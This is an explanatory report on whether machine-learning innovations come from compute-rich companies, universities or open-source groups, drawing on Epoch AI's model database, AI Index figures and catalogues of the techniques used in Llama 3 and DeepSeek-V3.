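# Where machine-learning innovations come from: compute-rich labs, universities and open-source communities

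## What the question asks and why the answer matters

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Its best-known products are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models have improved partly because companies train them with more computing power, or compute, and partly because researchers keep finding better methods. An algorithmic innovation is a new method that gives better results or needs fewer resources. It can be a new design for the network (an architecture), a rule for adjusting the network as it learns (an optimizer), a training procedure, a way of choosing or cleaning data, or a faster way to run an existing calculation.

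Much of the progress in AI comes from better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. A writer at Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, guesses a factor of ten, with a plausible range from 2 to 50, and suspects that better data explains much of the drop. Some of these methods came from companies with enormous clusters of chips, others from university departments and from volunteers with a few rented machines. It is still unclear how much each group contributed and whether access to chips explains the differences. The answers have some bearing on how fast AI will improve.

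### Training, compute and their units

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into predictions. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by working through trillions of them. Post-training then makes the model useful. It includes training on sample requests with good answers, using people's preferences between answers to steer the model (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and reinforcement learning on problems that need long reasoning.

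Pretraining long took nearly all training compute. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that it made up over 95% of the training cost of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024. Barnett warned in 2025 that this might not last, because developers were putting more and more compute into reinforcement learning.

The work runs on GPUs, chips originally designed for computer graphics that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A single calculation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total FLOP of a training run measures its size. Hardware capacity is the number of operations the available chips can perform per second, usually given in TFLOP/s, or trillions per second.

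An Nvidia H100, a standard GPU for this work in recent years, can perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second (1,000 TFLOP/s). A person doing one sum a second would need about 32 million years to match one second of its work. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that renting a chip of this class costs only $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

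The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, used a manageable amount of compute. Barnett estimates that they took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, all on one machine whose eight GPUs had a combined capacity of 85 TFLOP/s. A single H100 has a top speed almost twelve times that of the whole machine. At the 15 to 35% of top speed that Denain and Wu assume chips reach in pretraining, one H100 would finish the experiments in 32 to 75 hours and cost between $50 and $225 to rent.

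Training a finished model can take far more compute. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8×10²³ FLOP. That is roughly twenty thousand times the Transformer paper's total. Epoch AI records that the training took 1.7 million GPU-hours.

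Companies also use compute for purposes other than training the models they release. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes training compute from experimental compute, used to try out ideas, and inference compute, used to run existing models. The search for new methods relies mainly on experimental compute, and companies buy a great deal of it. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, synthetic data and similar work.

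### From an idea to a leading model

People who ask where a technique came from may be asking who had the idea first, who showed that it works, who made it work at large scale, or who built a leading model with it. Different organisations can be responsible for each of these, as the recent history of an optimizer called Muon shows.

For years nearly all developers of language models used the optimizer AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. Another optimizer, Muon, adjusts a whole matrix of parameters at once. Wen and colleagues trace this approach to two optimizers from 2018, Preconditioned SGD and Shampoo, so the date of the idea depends on whether one counts the general approach or only Muon. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in 2024, and it became popular through the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, as *Spectral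 Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) recounts.

It is hard to show that a new optimizer is an improvement. Inventors of new optimizers have commonly reported that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues at Stanford tested ten of them, including Muon, and tuned them all, and AdamW, with equal care. Changing one setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe doubled its speed on a small model, which means that many of the reported gains came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Muon and its closest relatives were still faster, but their advantage shrank from as much as 1.4 times AdamW's speed at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

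A company, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, made Muon work on much larger models. Its researchers added weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and adjusted the size of the updates, then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens, as *MuonAll* (2025) describes. Moonshot later scaled up to a trillion parameters. *Dion3* (2026) attributes this success partly to luck: the software libraries of the time stored data in a layout that suited Muon, most matrices in Moonshot's model were small, and the company's method of dividing work among many chips also divided Muon's calculations with little extra communication between them.

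Larger models can also reveal faults that don't show up in small ones. Muon relies on an approximate calculation, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* predicts that the approximation will fail in some late layers of the very largest models unless developers refine it. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, uses a more accurate version of the calculation in its DeepSeek-V4, and Moonshot built its Kimi K2 with its own variant of Muon.

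Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described plenty of ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", Epoch AI reports. Other ideas work only on larger models. Epoch AI suggests in the same article that RLHF and training for reasoning would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, although people could have had both ideas then. If so, a group without a large cluster might have the right idea and no way of finding out.

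Building a leading model may take very little novelty. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while methods shared across the field raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Better methods mattered more for models trained with less compute. Shared methods and techniques particular to one developer or model together reduced the compute needed to reach modest capability by a factor of up to 8,000. The study leaves out reasoning models, so its figures may not apply to the newest systems.

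The usual source for comparing universities with companies is Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes only models that someone has trained. For example, it includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, an early learning machine that Marvin Minsky built, but excludes his theoretical dissertation on the same subject. A count of its entries therefore measures who builds models and can miss the people who had the ideas behind them.

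### Who belongs to which group

A compute-rich lab is an organisation, nearly always a company, with far larger computing clusters than a university group can use. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A year earlier, the largest site could have completed more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

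University groups work with far less hardware. Wen and colleagues compared optimizers on 128 Google chips, which they equate to about 12 H100s. Another team studying the same problem at the same time seems to have used between one and eight H100s for most of its experiments, and ranked the optimizers differently. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments, which each team had chosen to suit its hardware. So the amount of hardware may have influenced which optimizer looked best, even though both studies were small.

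Independent researchers and open-source groups work outside both compute-rich labs and universities. They publicly share their code and often their trained models. They typically rent or borrow hardware or rely on donated computing time. Epoch AI puts some of them in its "research collective" category.

Many cases fit none of these descriptions well. According to Denain and Wu, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on research compute over twelve months. No ordinary university group could match that, but OpenAI's bill for 2024 was more than twenty times the larger figure, so calling all three "industry" hides most of the difference. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle trains its own language models but is neither a company nor a university, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists it as a nonprofit.

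Joint papers are also hard to classify because researchers define them differently. Epoch AI counts a model as a collaboration when at least 30% of its authors come from industry and at least 30% from academia. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) treats any team with members from both as mixed. A paper by nine professors and one company engineer is therefore mixed under the second definition but isn't a collaboration under Epoch AI's, because only 10% of its authors come from industry.

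Some authors are affiliated with both a university and a company. The economist Anton Korinek, a co-author of Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) uses each author's primary affiliation, so somebody has to decide which employer comes first when an author has more than one.

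A simpler convention for a single innovation is to define its origin as the earliest publication that introduced it, with the author affiliations listed there. This is easy to check, but Barnett, who uses a similar method, concedes that it ignores the earlier work on which an innovation builds.

### Why 2017 is the usual dividing line

Universities led the field early on. Liang and colleagues point to the formal introduction of backpropagation, the standard way of computing how to adjust a network, and to ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped start the deep-learning boom. Their examples of later breakthroughs come mostly from companies, including the Transformer, which a team mainly at Google published in 2017, drawing on earlier university work.

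The Transformer replaced LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time. Its advantage over them grows with the size of the training run, which makes it a scale-dependent innovation. In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM for the same result at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3×10¹⁶. The paper's estimates suggest that this switch and one other change, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, could explain most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. That conclusion extrapolates from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs of 10²³, and it may not hold in larger experiments.

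*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $40 million to train, counting only the wear on the hardware during the run. Buying that hardware cost about $800 million, so a university that wanted to do the same would have had to raise that much or rent from someone who had.

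2017 was not a clean break. The rise in costs and the run of breakthroughs from companies both began a little earlier. Microsoft's image-recognition network ResNet, for example, dates from 2015. A university could also easily have run the Transformer experiments, which used 4×10¹⁹ FLOP.

### What depends on the answer

AI companies are trying to automate their own research. Their systems already write most of their code, and Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches human experts at this work, the chips of one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. The largest new data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so at first all these researchers would have to share a roughly fixed stock of chips. Adding researchers, human or AI, without adding chips speeds progress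 a lot if good ideas need mainly people, but only a little if research needs ever more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, and how much with twice the compute. Existing data give no clear answer. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to the same figures from four companies and got opposite results. Tadepalli's simulations, with chips and human staff fixed, produce a self-sustaining acceleration 49% of the time, but they leave out the possibility that experiments run short of compute.

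The answer also matters to governments. Export controls and proposed caps on compute restrict access to chips, and as Barnett points out, they can slow the discovery of new methods only to the extent that discovery depends on chips.

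## Who builds the notable models

Most published figures on whether companies or universities lead in AI come from Epoch AI's database of machine-learning models. The database covers 3,731 models, the oldest from the 1950s, and Epoch AI has marked 1,128 of them as notable. Stanford's yearly AI Index and the charts on the statistics website Our World in Data both use this database for their sector figures, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

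### How a model gets onto the list

A model has to pass only one of several tests, which Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out:

- it has more than 5,000 citations;
- its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million people use it each month;
- it was the best model of its time at a task people care about;
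- it has a similar level of historical significance.

Staff can also add a model at their own discretion, for instance one that does an important job unusually cheaply. The usual evidence that a model was the best of its time is a record on a recognised benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Meta's Llama 2 70B qualifies for its historical significance, use, citations and training cost, but not for a benchmark record.

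Epoch AI's staff find new models by watching the news, benchmarks and announcements from the leading labs. They usually add a prominent release to their database within days, but a lesser-known one may take months.

A model's sector depends on where its authors work. A model counts as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from each sector, so one by eight people at Google and two at Stanford presumably counts as industry.

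The tests have changed over the years. An older description, which remains in Our World in Data's *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025), sets the citation threshold at 1,000 and does not mention training cost. The compilers acknowledged there that they selected models from 2020 onwards subjectively, because the criteria were harder to assess for new work. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, an overview of the database, still gives the threshold as 1,000.

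### How companies overtook universities

According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), universities released more notable models than companies until 2014, and companies have led since. A handful of additions to the database could move that crossover by a year or two, because it has only about 30 notable models for 2014. Coverage before 2010 is even thinner and relies mainly on textbooks and reviews.

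The recent figures come from three successive editions of the AI Index. The 2023 figures are in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), and the 2023 share is in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025).

| Year of release | Industry | Collaboration | Academia | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51 | 21 | 15 | about 60% |
| 2024 | 55 | 5 | 0 | 90.2% |
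| 2025 | 87 | 5 | 1 | 91.6% |

The total for 2024 also includes one joint model from industry and government, and the total for 2025 includes two that Stanford HAI classes as "other". Our World in Data updated its version of the series on 26 November 2026, but its count for 2026 is incomplete, so 2025 is the latest full year.

Purely academic models and collaborations together fell from 36 in 2023 to 5 in 2024, a drop that looks too sudden to be entirely real. Stanford HAI warns that the count of zero for academia in 2024 means only that Epoch AI had not identified any notable academic models, and that highly cited papers can take years to become prominent. A company's model can qualify immediately because of its cost. But slow recognition can't explain the whole drop, because the 2023 figures already included 15 academic models when they were published in April 2024, also only a few months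 after the year ended. Changes in how Epoch AI selects models may explain some of the rest.

The counts also change between editions as Epoch AI adds and reclassifies models. The 2025 edition had 61 notable models for 2024, and the 2026 edition has 98 for the same year. The total for 2018 fell from 51 to 37, perhaps because of the higher citation threshold. Counts differ even within the 2026 edition. The full chapter lists 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China in 2025, while the online summary, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), lists 59 and 35. Industry's share was about 90% in two consecutive editions, so the broad picture is more reliable than any single count.

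Three companies released 44% of the notable models in 2025: OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. Google, including DeepMind, has produced 191 since 2014. Stanford and Tsinghua, the most prolific universities, have produced 26 each over the same period.

The same lists show that the sector labels can hide a lot of university work. Tsinghua contributed to four notable models in 2025 and the University of Illinois to three, although Epoch AI classed only one model that year as academic. Nearly all of these universities' models must have been joint projects with companies or other bodies, and some may have fallen below the 30% threshold.

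### The largest models

A count of notable models gives a small, much-cited network the same weight as GPT-4. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) took about 650 notable models from an earlier version of Epoch AI's data and looked separately at the quarter that used the most compute relative to others of their time. University labs built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams have dominated since 2017 and built about 81% in 2022. Mixed teams have built around 20% since 2012, up from single digits in the early 2000s.

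Besiroglu and colleagues also removed an obvious bias toward companies. At the time, a model could count as notable because many people used it or because its developer had deployed it somewhere prominent, and companies already have customers. Companies still dominated after the researchers dropped both tests and kept only models that had advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or ranked among the most cited tenth of machine-learning publications from the same period.

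The gap was widest among self-supervised models, which learn from data without human labels, as language models do in pretraining. The largest from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States but used less than 1% of the compute that went into the largest industry model. Of the 23 models released in 2022 with more than a billion parameters, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

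Epoch AI expects its most confident estimates of training compute to be accurate to within a factor of 3 and its most speculative to within a factor of 30. Errors of that size are too small to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold, and the compute used to train the largest models has grown by far more than that. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index estimates that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped make GPUs standard, took about 470 petaFLOP to train (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations), and that OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 38 billion petaFLOP, or 80 million times as much.

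Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the average industry model in 2021 was 29 times larger than the average academic one, measured by number of parameters. This widely quoted figure covers only models tested on ImageNet, as Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* makes clear, so it concerns image recognition and not language models. Eastwood's *Study*, an MIT article about the work, applies it to industry models in general. Parameter count is also only a rough guide to training compute.

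Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson also checked who had the leading model on 20 benchmarks, in areas from translation to robotics. Industry, alone or with universities, led 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2022. These figures are not comparable with the AI Index shares because they count all joint work as industry's. If the AI Index did the same, industry's share of the 87 models in the table for 2023 would rise from 59% to 83%. Still, the rise from 26% is too steep for the definition alone to explain. Liang and colleagues, who counted 173 notable models, also found that industry teams propose more record-setting ones, according to *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026).

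### The hardware behind ordinary papers

Researchers can test many ideas without training models near the size of GPT-4, so the hardware they use for ordinary papers may matter more for discovery. Besiroglu and colleagues compiled data on the hardware that researchers reported using in papers at NeurIPS 2021, a major machine-learning conference. Groups with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as that of groups without them. Around 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic teams, while some had no more than a typical university group.

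A fivefold gap is far smaller than the gap between the largest models. If that were the only difference, a university group could often run the same experiment by taking a few more days.

The comparison probably understates the difference, however. It uses the top speed of the hardware and doesn't account for how long each group ran it. A team whose chips are five times as fast and run for ten times as long does fifty times as many operations. The industry category also includes university teams with a company co-author, some of whom may have used university machines. The papers also predate the recent boom in spending on compute.

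Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the gap to money, a shortage of engineers who can run large clusters, and the cheap or free access to computing that researchers get when their employer owns data centres. They add that academics study a wider range of subjects, many of which don't need much computing, so part of the gap may be a matter of choice.

Evidence from Canada suggests that many academics want more computing power. Brookings reports that university researchers' demand for GPUs on the national research computing platform grew 25-fold from 2013, and that in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of it. Public budgets are small compared with industry spending. US federal agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, roughly what Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

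Universities also tend to account for a smaller share of research in fields that come to need more compute. Besiroglu and colleagues examined about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in the 25 largest areas of machine learning. A 10% rise in compute-related words in an area's abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%.

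The measure is crude because its word list includes "size", "million" and "days" as well as "GPU". Causation could also run the other way. Companies may move into a field for commercial reasons and bring their hardware, which would raise both industry's share and mentions of compute.

Many academics have responded by working on models that companies built. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers that used or studied BERT-family models rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, almost 3% of that year's papers. Some of these papers changed the architecture or proposed new techniques. Universities can do this work without paying for the original training run.

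### Models and the ideas inside them

Each entry in the database credits whoever trained the finished model, even though that model may combine dozens of methods developed elsewhere. An entry for Kimi K2, for example, credits only Moonshot, not the inventors of the Muon optimizer. Optimizers and faster ways to run existing calculations can't have their own entries because they aren't trained models.

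Even research that involves training may not count. Epoch AI gives the example of *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, a study of how performance changes with scale. It fails every test because it has too few citations, its models used little compute, and it didn't try to set a record. These tests don't measure whether its findings helped anyone build a better model.

The tests for notability favour large developers. A model can qualify because its training cost more than $1 million, so the list naturally includes many organisations with large budgets. Once the most expensive model has cost more than $100 million, the 1% rule raises the threshold above $1 million, and a project that would have qualified on cost a few years earlier no longer does. The test of a million monthly users favours companies with products to sell.

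Benchmark records are open to anyone in principle, but larger training runs tend to give better scores, so when two groups use the same methods, the one with the larger budget will usually take the record. Universities probably have their best chance of getting a model counted as notable through citations, though Epoch AI now requires five times as many as before.

These biases don't explain the whole trend, because companies also dominated the sample of Besiroglu and colleagues, who didn't choose models by cost or popularity. But their main result concerns the quarter of models that used the most compute. It is strong evidence about who could afford large training runs, but tells us very little about who invented the methods.

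Thompson doubts that innovation can be neatly separated from building models. In drug research, he argues, universities can find a promising target at reasonable cost and companies can then pay for the clinical trials. Eastwood quotes him as saying that with AI "you can't break it apart in an easy way", because the developers of a new version of ChatGPT have to build on the entire existing model. If Thompson is right, the companies that train the leading models also have most of the opportunities to improve them, and a count of models is a reasonable guide to innovation.

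Muon is a counterexample, since its inventors worked on small models and a company scaled it up later. But one example doesn't show how common such cases are. To find out, someone has to identify the techniques used in the leading models and trace each one to the people who published it first.

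## Tracing the techniques inside large language models

A researcher can find out who invented the methods in a language model by reading the developer's technical reports, listing the methods they describe, finding the publication that introduced each one, and recording where its authors worked. Every step requires judgement, and a different choice can change whether a method is credited to a university or a company.

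### Thirty-six innovations in two models

Barnett did this for Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models (anyone can download their trained parameters). Both were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers had published extensive details of the training. Llama 3 builds on two earlier Llama models and DeepSeek-V3 on DeepSeek-V2, so the search covered all five. A method qualified if the developers used it in pretraining or cited it as the inspiration for something they used, even if it wasn't highly cited elsewhere.

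The resulting catalogue has 36 entries. The Llama models account for 24 and the DeepSeek models for 17, including five that relate to both. Barnett labels each entry "Academic" or "Industry" but gives no totals, because the paper is about compute. Adding up the labels gives 7 academic and 29 industry entries, so universities account for 19% of the catalogue.

The academic entries are:

- warp specialization (2014), which gives different groups of threads on a GPU different jobs;
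- byte-pair encoding (2015), which builds tokens out of frequent sequences of characters;
- AdamW (2017), the long-standard optimizer;
- RMSNorm (2019), which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep training stable;
- FlashAttention (2022), a faster way to run attention, the calculation that relates the tokens of a text to one another;
- context parallelism (2023), which divides a long text among many chips;
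- annealing on high-quality data (2024), which ends the training run on especially good text.

Some of these are small changes to existing tools. AdamW modifies Adam, an older optimizer that scales the adjustment to each parameter according to that parameter's recent history. Programmers usually added weight decay in a way that made Adam scale the decay too. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), Loshchilov and Hutter, both at the University of Freiburg, applied the decay as a separate step, which substantially improved Adam's results on image classification. RMSNorm simplifies an earlier technique, layer normalization. The experiments for *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) ran on a publicly funded computing service at the University of Cambridge.

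The split varies by type of method:

| Category | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 1 | 7 |
| Data and tokenization | 2 | 2 |
| Cheaper or faster calculations | 2 | 5 |
| Scaling laws | 0 | 2 |
| Training across many chips | 1 | 8 |
| Other changes to training | 1 | 5 |

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of training text, so that developers can choose a good balance between the two.

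Methods for training across many chips come almost entirely from companies, which is unsurprising because testing them requires many chips. *Megatron-LM* (2019) introduced the catalogue's version of tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations within each layer among several GPUs, and reports tests on 512 of them. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) combined it with two other methods, one that gives different layers to different chips and one that gives them different pieces of text. They ran the combination, called PTD-P, on 3,072 GPUs and reached 52% of the chips' theoretical top speed with a trillion-parameter model. Industry would still lead without these methods, as universities have only 6 of the other 27 entries, or 22%.

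The dates suggest a shift towards companies. Both entries from before 2017 are academic, but universities produced only two of the nine from 2017 to 2020 and three of the 25 from 2021 to 2024. However, two entries are a very poor sample of the work done before 2017. Both families of models rely on older inventions that aren't in the catalogue, probably because developers see no need to explain methods that everyone has used for years.

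Even so, the tally shows a university contribution that a count of models would miss, because companies built both models. Two of the five methods that both families use, byte-pair encoding and AdamW, came from universities, compared with five of the 31 that only one family uses. These numbers are too small to show that university methods spread more widely.

A tally also gives RMSNorm the same weight as the Transformer. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that innovations differ greatly in importance. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The innovations tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain at small scale, and others in the literature for less than another tenfold. Much of the rest seems to come from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and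 the amount of training text. Barnett lists both, the second as "Chinchilla scaling laws", and codes them as industry. Weighting the entries by their effect would therefore probably increase industry's share.

### What the catalogue leaves out

Developers tend to cite their own work. Barnett points out that DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3, so the catalogue probably overstates the Chinese contribution. It may also overstate industry's contribution, since companies developed both models. Without DeepSeek's five, universities' share of the whole catalogue would rise from 19% to 23%. The catalogue also includes Meta's own work, such as the scaling laws it worked out for Llama 3.

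DeepSeek's engineers presumably designed their methods for the models they were building, so citing their own work isn't necessarily a distortion. But two of the company's five entries repeat ideas that already have an entry from another team. These are fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to supply a missing passage, and multi-token prediction, in which it learns to predict several upcoming tokens at once. The 36 entries therefore contain at most 34 distinct ideas.

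The catalogue also leaves out post-training, including RLHF and reinforcement learning for reasoning. Barnett's two examples of reinforcement learning for reasoning, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, both come from companies, but two examples are too few to show where post-training techniques generally come from. Post-training usually took much less compute than pretraining at the time, so universities may have found it easier to experiment with.

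Closed models are also missing, because Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish enough about how they train them. Any methods these companies have developed and kept secret would add to industry's total, but the published methods they use could come from anywhere.

The newest entry dates from December 2024, so the catalogue omits techniques adopted later, such as Muon. It also has only two labels, and neither obviously fits independent researchers, open-source groups or a nonprofit such as Ai2.

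### An earlier count of companies' innovations

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, had already traced innovations to compare companies. They listed innovations from a survey of research on large language models, including post-training methods such as RLHF. They then looked for each one in the ten largest models by training compute that had adequate public documentation by June 2023, including Google's PaLM, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's first LLaMA. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were too poorly documented to include.

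The published results cover 26 innovations that had at least one company affiliation and appeared in at least one of the ten models. Each model that uses an innovation counts as one adoption, so an innovation can have up to ten adoptions.

| Company | Innovations | Adoptions |
|---|---|---|
| Google, without DeepMind | 14 | 55 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 |

Innovations from each of the three companies appeared, on average, in about four of the ten models. Google therefore led because it had more innovations, not because other developers were more likely to adopt each one.

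Cottier and colleagues note that OpenAI ranks ahead of Meta only because they credit it with in-context prompting, which means putting examples of a task into a model's input so that it can do the task without further training. They also had to decide what counted as an adoption when a paper was ambiguous, and they credited a model with a post-training method if the same company later applied the method to a variant of that model. They call their choices of innovations, origins and models "somewhat arbitrary" and urge particular caution with the results.

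These figures can't show industry's share of innovation, because the list leaves out every innovation with only academic affiliations. One of these is Adam, which was used to train the original Transformer and was modified to make AdamW. Epoch's full dataset, *Origin and occurrence of LLM innovations* (2023), includes the academic innovations, with one sheet for origins and another for adoptions. Readers could use it to calculate each sector's share, which the paper doesn't report.

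### Finding the first paper

When Cottier and colleagues looked for the earliest publication of each innovation, they included preprints but considered only work they could reach by following references back from the survey or from one of the ten models' papers. This makes the search manageable, but an earlier paper that can't be reached this way gets no credit.

The rule didn't settle every case. Most models since the original Transformer normalize the numbers that go into each part of a layer instead of the numbers that come out, which is called pre-normalization. *Megatron-LM* cites OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT for the idea. Cottier and colleagues found no explicit mention of it in the BERT paper, and the GPT-2 paper cites earlier work on image recognition, which used a different architecture. They chose a 2019 paper by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli, the earliest use in a Transformer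 that they could find. Nearly all the candidates came from companies, so the choice affected how credit was divided among companies more than how it was divided among sectors.

They gave up on tracing weight decay and left it out, because its history goes back at least as far as a statistical technique from the 1940s. Barnett's catalogue does credit the University of Freiburg with AdamW, which introduced a better way of applying weight decay. A refinement with a clear date can be easier to list than the older idea it refines.

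Different lists can also pick different steps in the same development. A Transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, and each normally stores its own data about earlier tokens. In multi-query attention, from 2019, all the heads share one set of stored data, which saves memory. *GQA* (2023) introduced a compromise, grouped-query attention, in which small groups of heads share a set. Cottier and colleagues list the 2019 method, and Barnett lists the 2023 one. Both methods came from Google, so the choice changes the date by four years but not the sector.

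In the catalogued paper on multi-token prediction, *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues acknowledge that another team studied the idea in 2020. They contributed a version that needs no extra training time or memory, and evidence that it works on larger models. They trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, on computer code. The method made the small models worse, but the 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than a model of the same size with ordinary training.

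Gloeckle and colleagues think this is probably why others had largely overlooked the method. If so, the credit in the catalogue goes to the team that could test the idea on large enough models. Barnett does describe the entries as papers "introducing or validating" an innovation, which can be quite different achievements. Counting validation favours organisations with plenty of compute.

DeepSeekMoE, one of DeepSeek's five entries, also combines old and new ideas. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model have more parameters without more calculations for each token. *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024) traces the general approach to papers from 1991 and 1994.

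They split the experts into smaller ones so that the model could combine them in more ways. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations, while choosing 8 out of 64 allows more than 4 billion. They also set aside some experts to process every token, and they credit the prototype of this idea to a 2022 paper by another team. The catalogue therefore lists two changes as a single entry, though only the first appears to be new.

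### Whose affiliation counts

Once researchers have found the right paper, they still have to assign it to a sector. Cottier and colleagues name layer normalization (LayerNorm) as one of Google's most widely adopted innovations. But *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) lists a University of Toronto affiliation for all three authors and a Google affiliation only for Geoffrey Hinton.

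Under Epoch AI's 30% rule for collaborations, the paper is academic if Hinton counts as a Toronto professor. If he counts as a Google employee, a third of its authors come from industry, which makes it a collaboration.

The industry column of Barnett's catalogue contains joint papers as well. At least four of its 29 entries have an author with a university affiliation:

| Innovation | Authors | Authors who list a university | Of these, authors who also list a company |
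|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| PTD-P | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| LLM.int8() | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 17 | 4 | 3 |

LLM.int8() is the hardest to classify. It stores most of a model's numbers in 8 bits each, which halves the memory needed to run the model, and keeps a few unusually large values in a more precise format. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) showed in *LLM.int8()* that this worked without loss of performance on models with up to 175 billion parameters. Dettmers, the first author, lists only the University of Washington as his affiliation, Lewis lists only Facebook, and Luke Zettlemoyer lists both. Younes Belkada lists the company Hugging Face and ENS Paris-Saclay, a French university.

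Barnett codes the paper as industry. This fits the 30% rule if Zettlemoyer and Belkada count as company employees, because academics then make up 25% of the team. If one of them counts as an academic, the paper is a collaboration, and if both do, it is academic.

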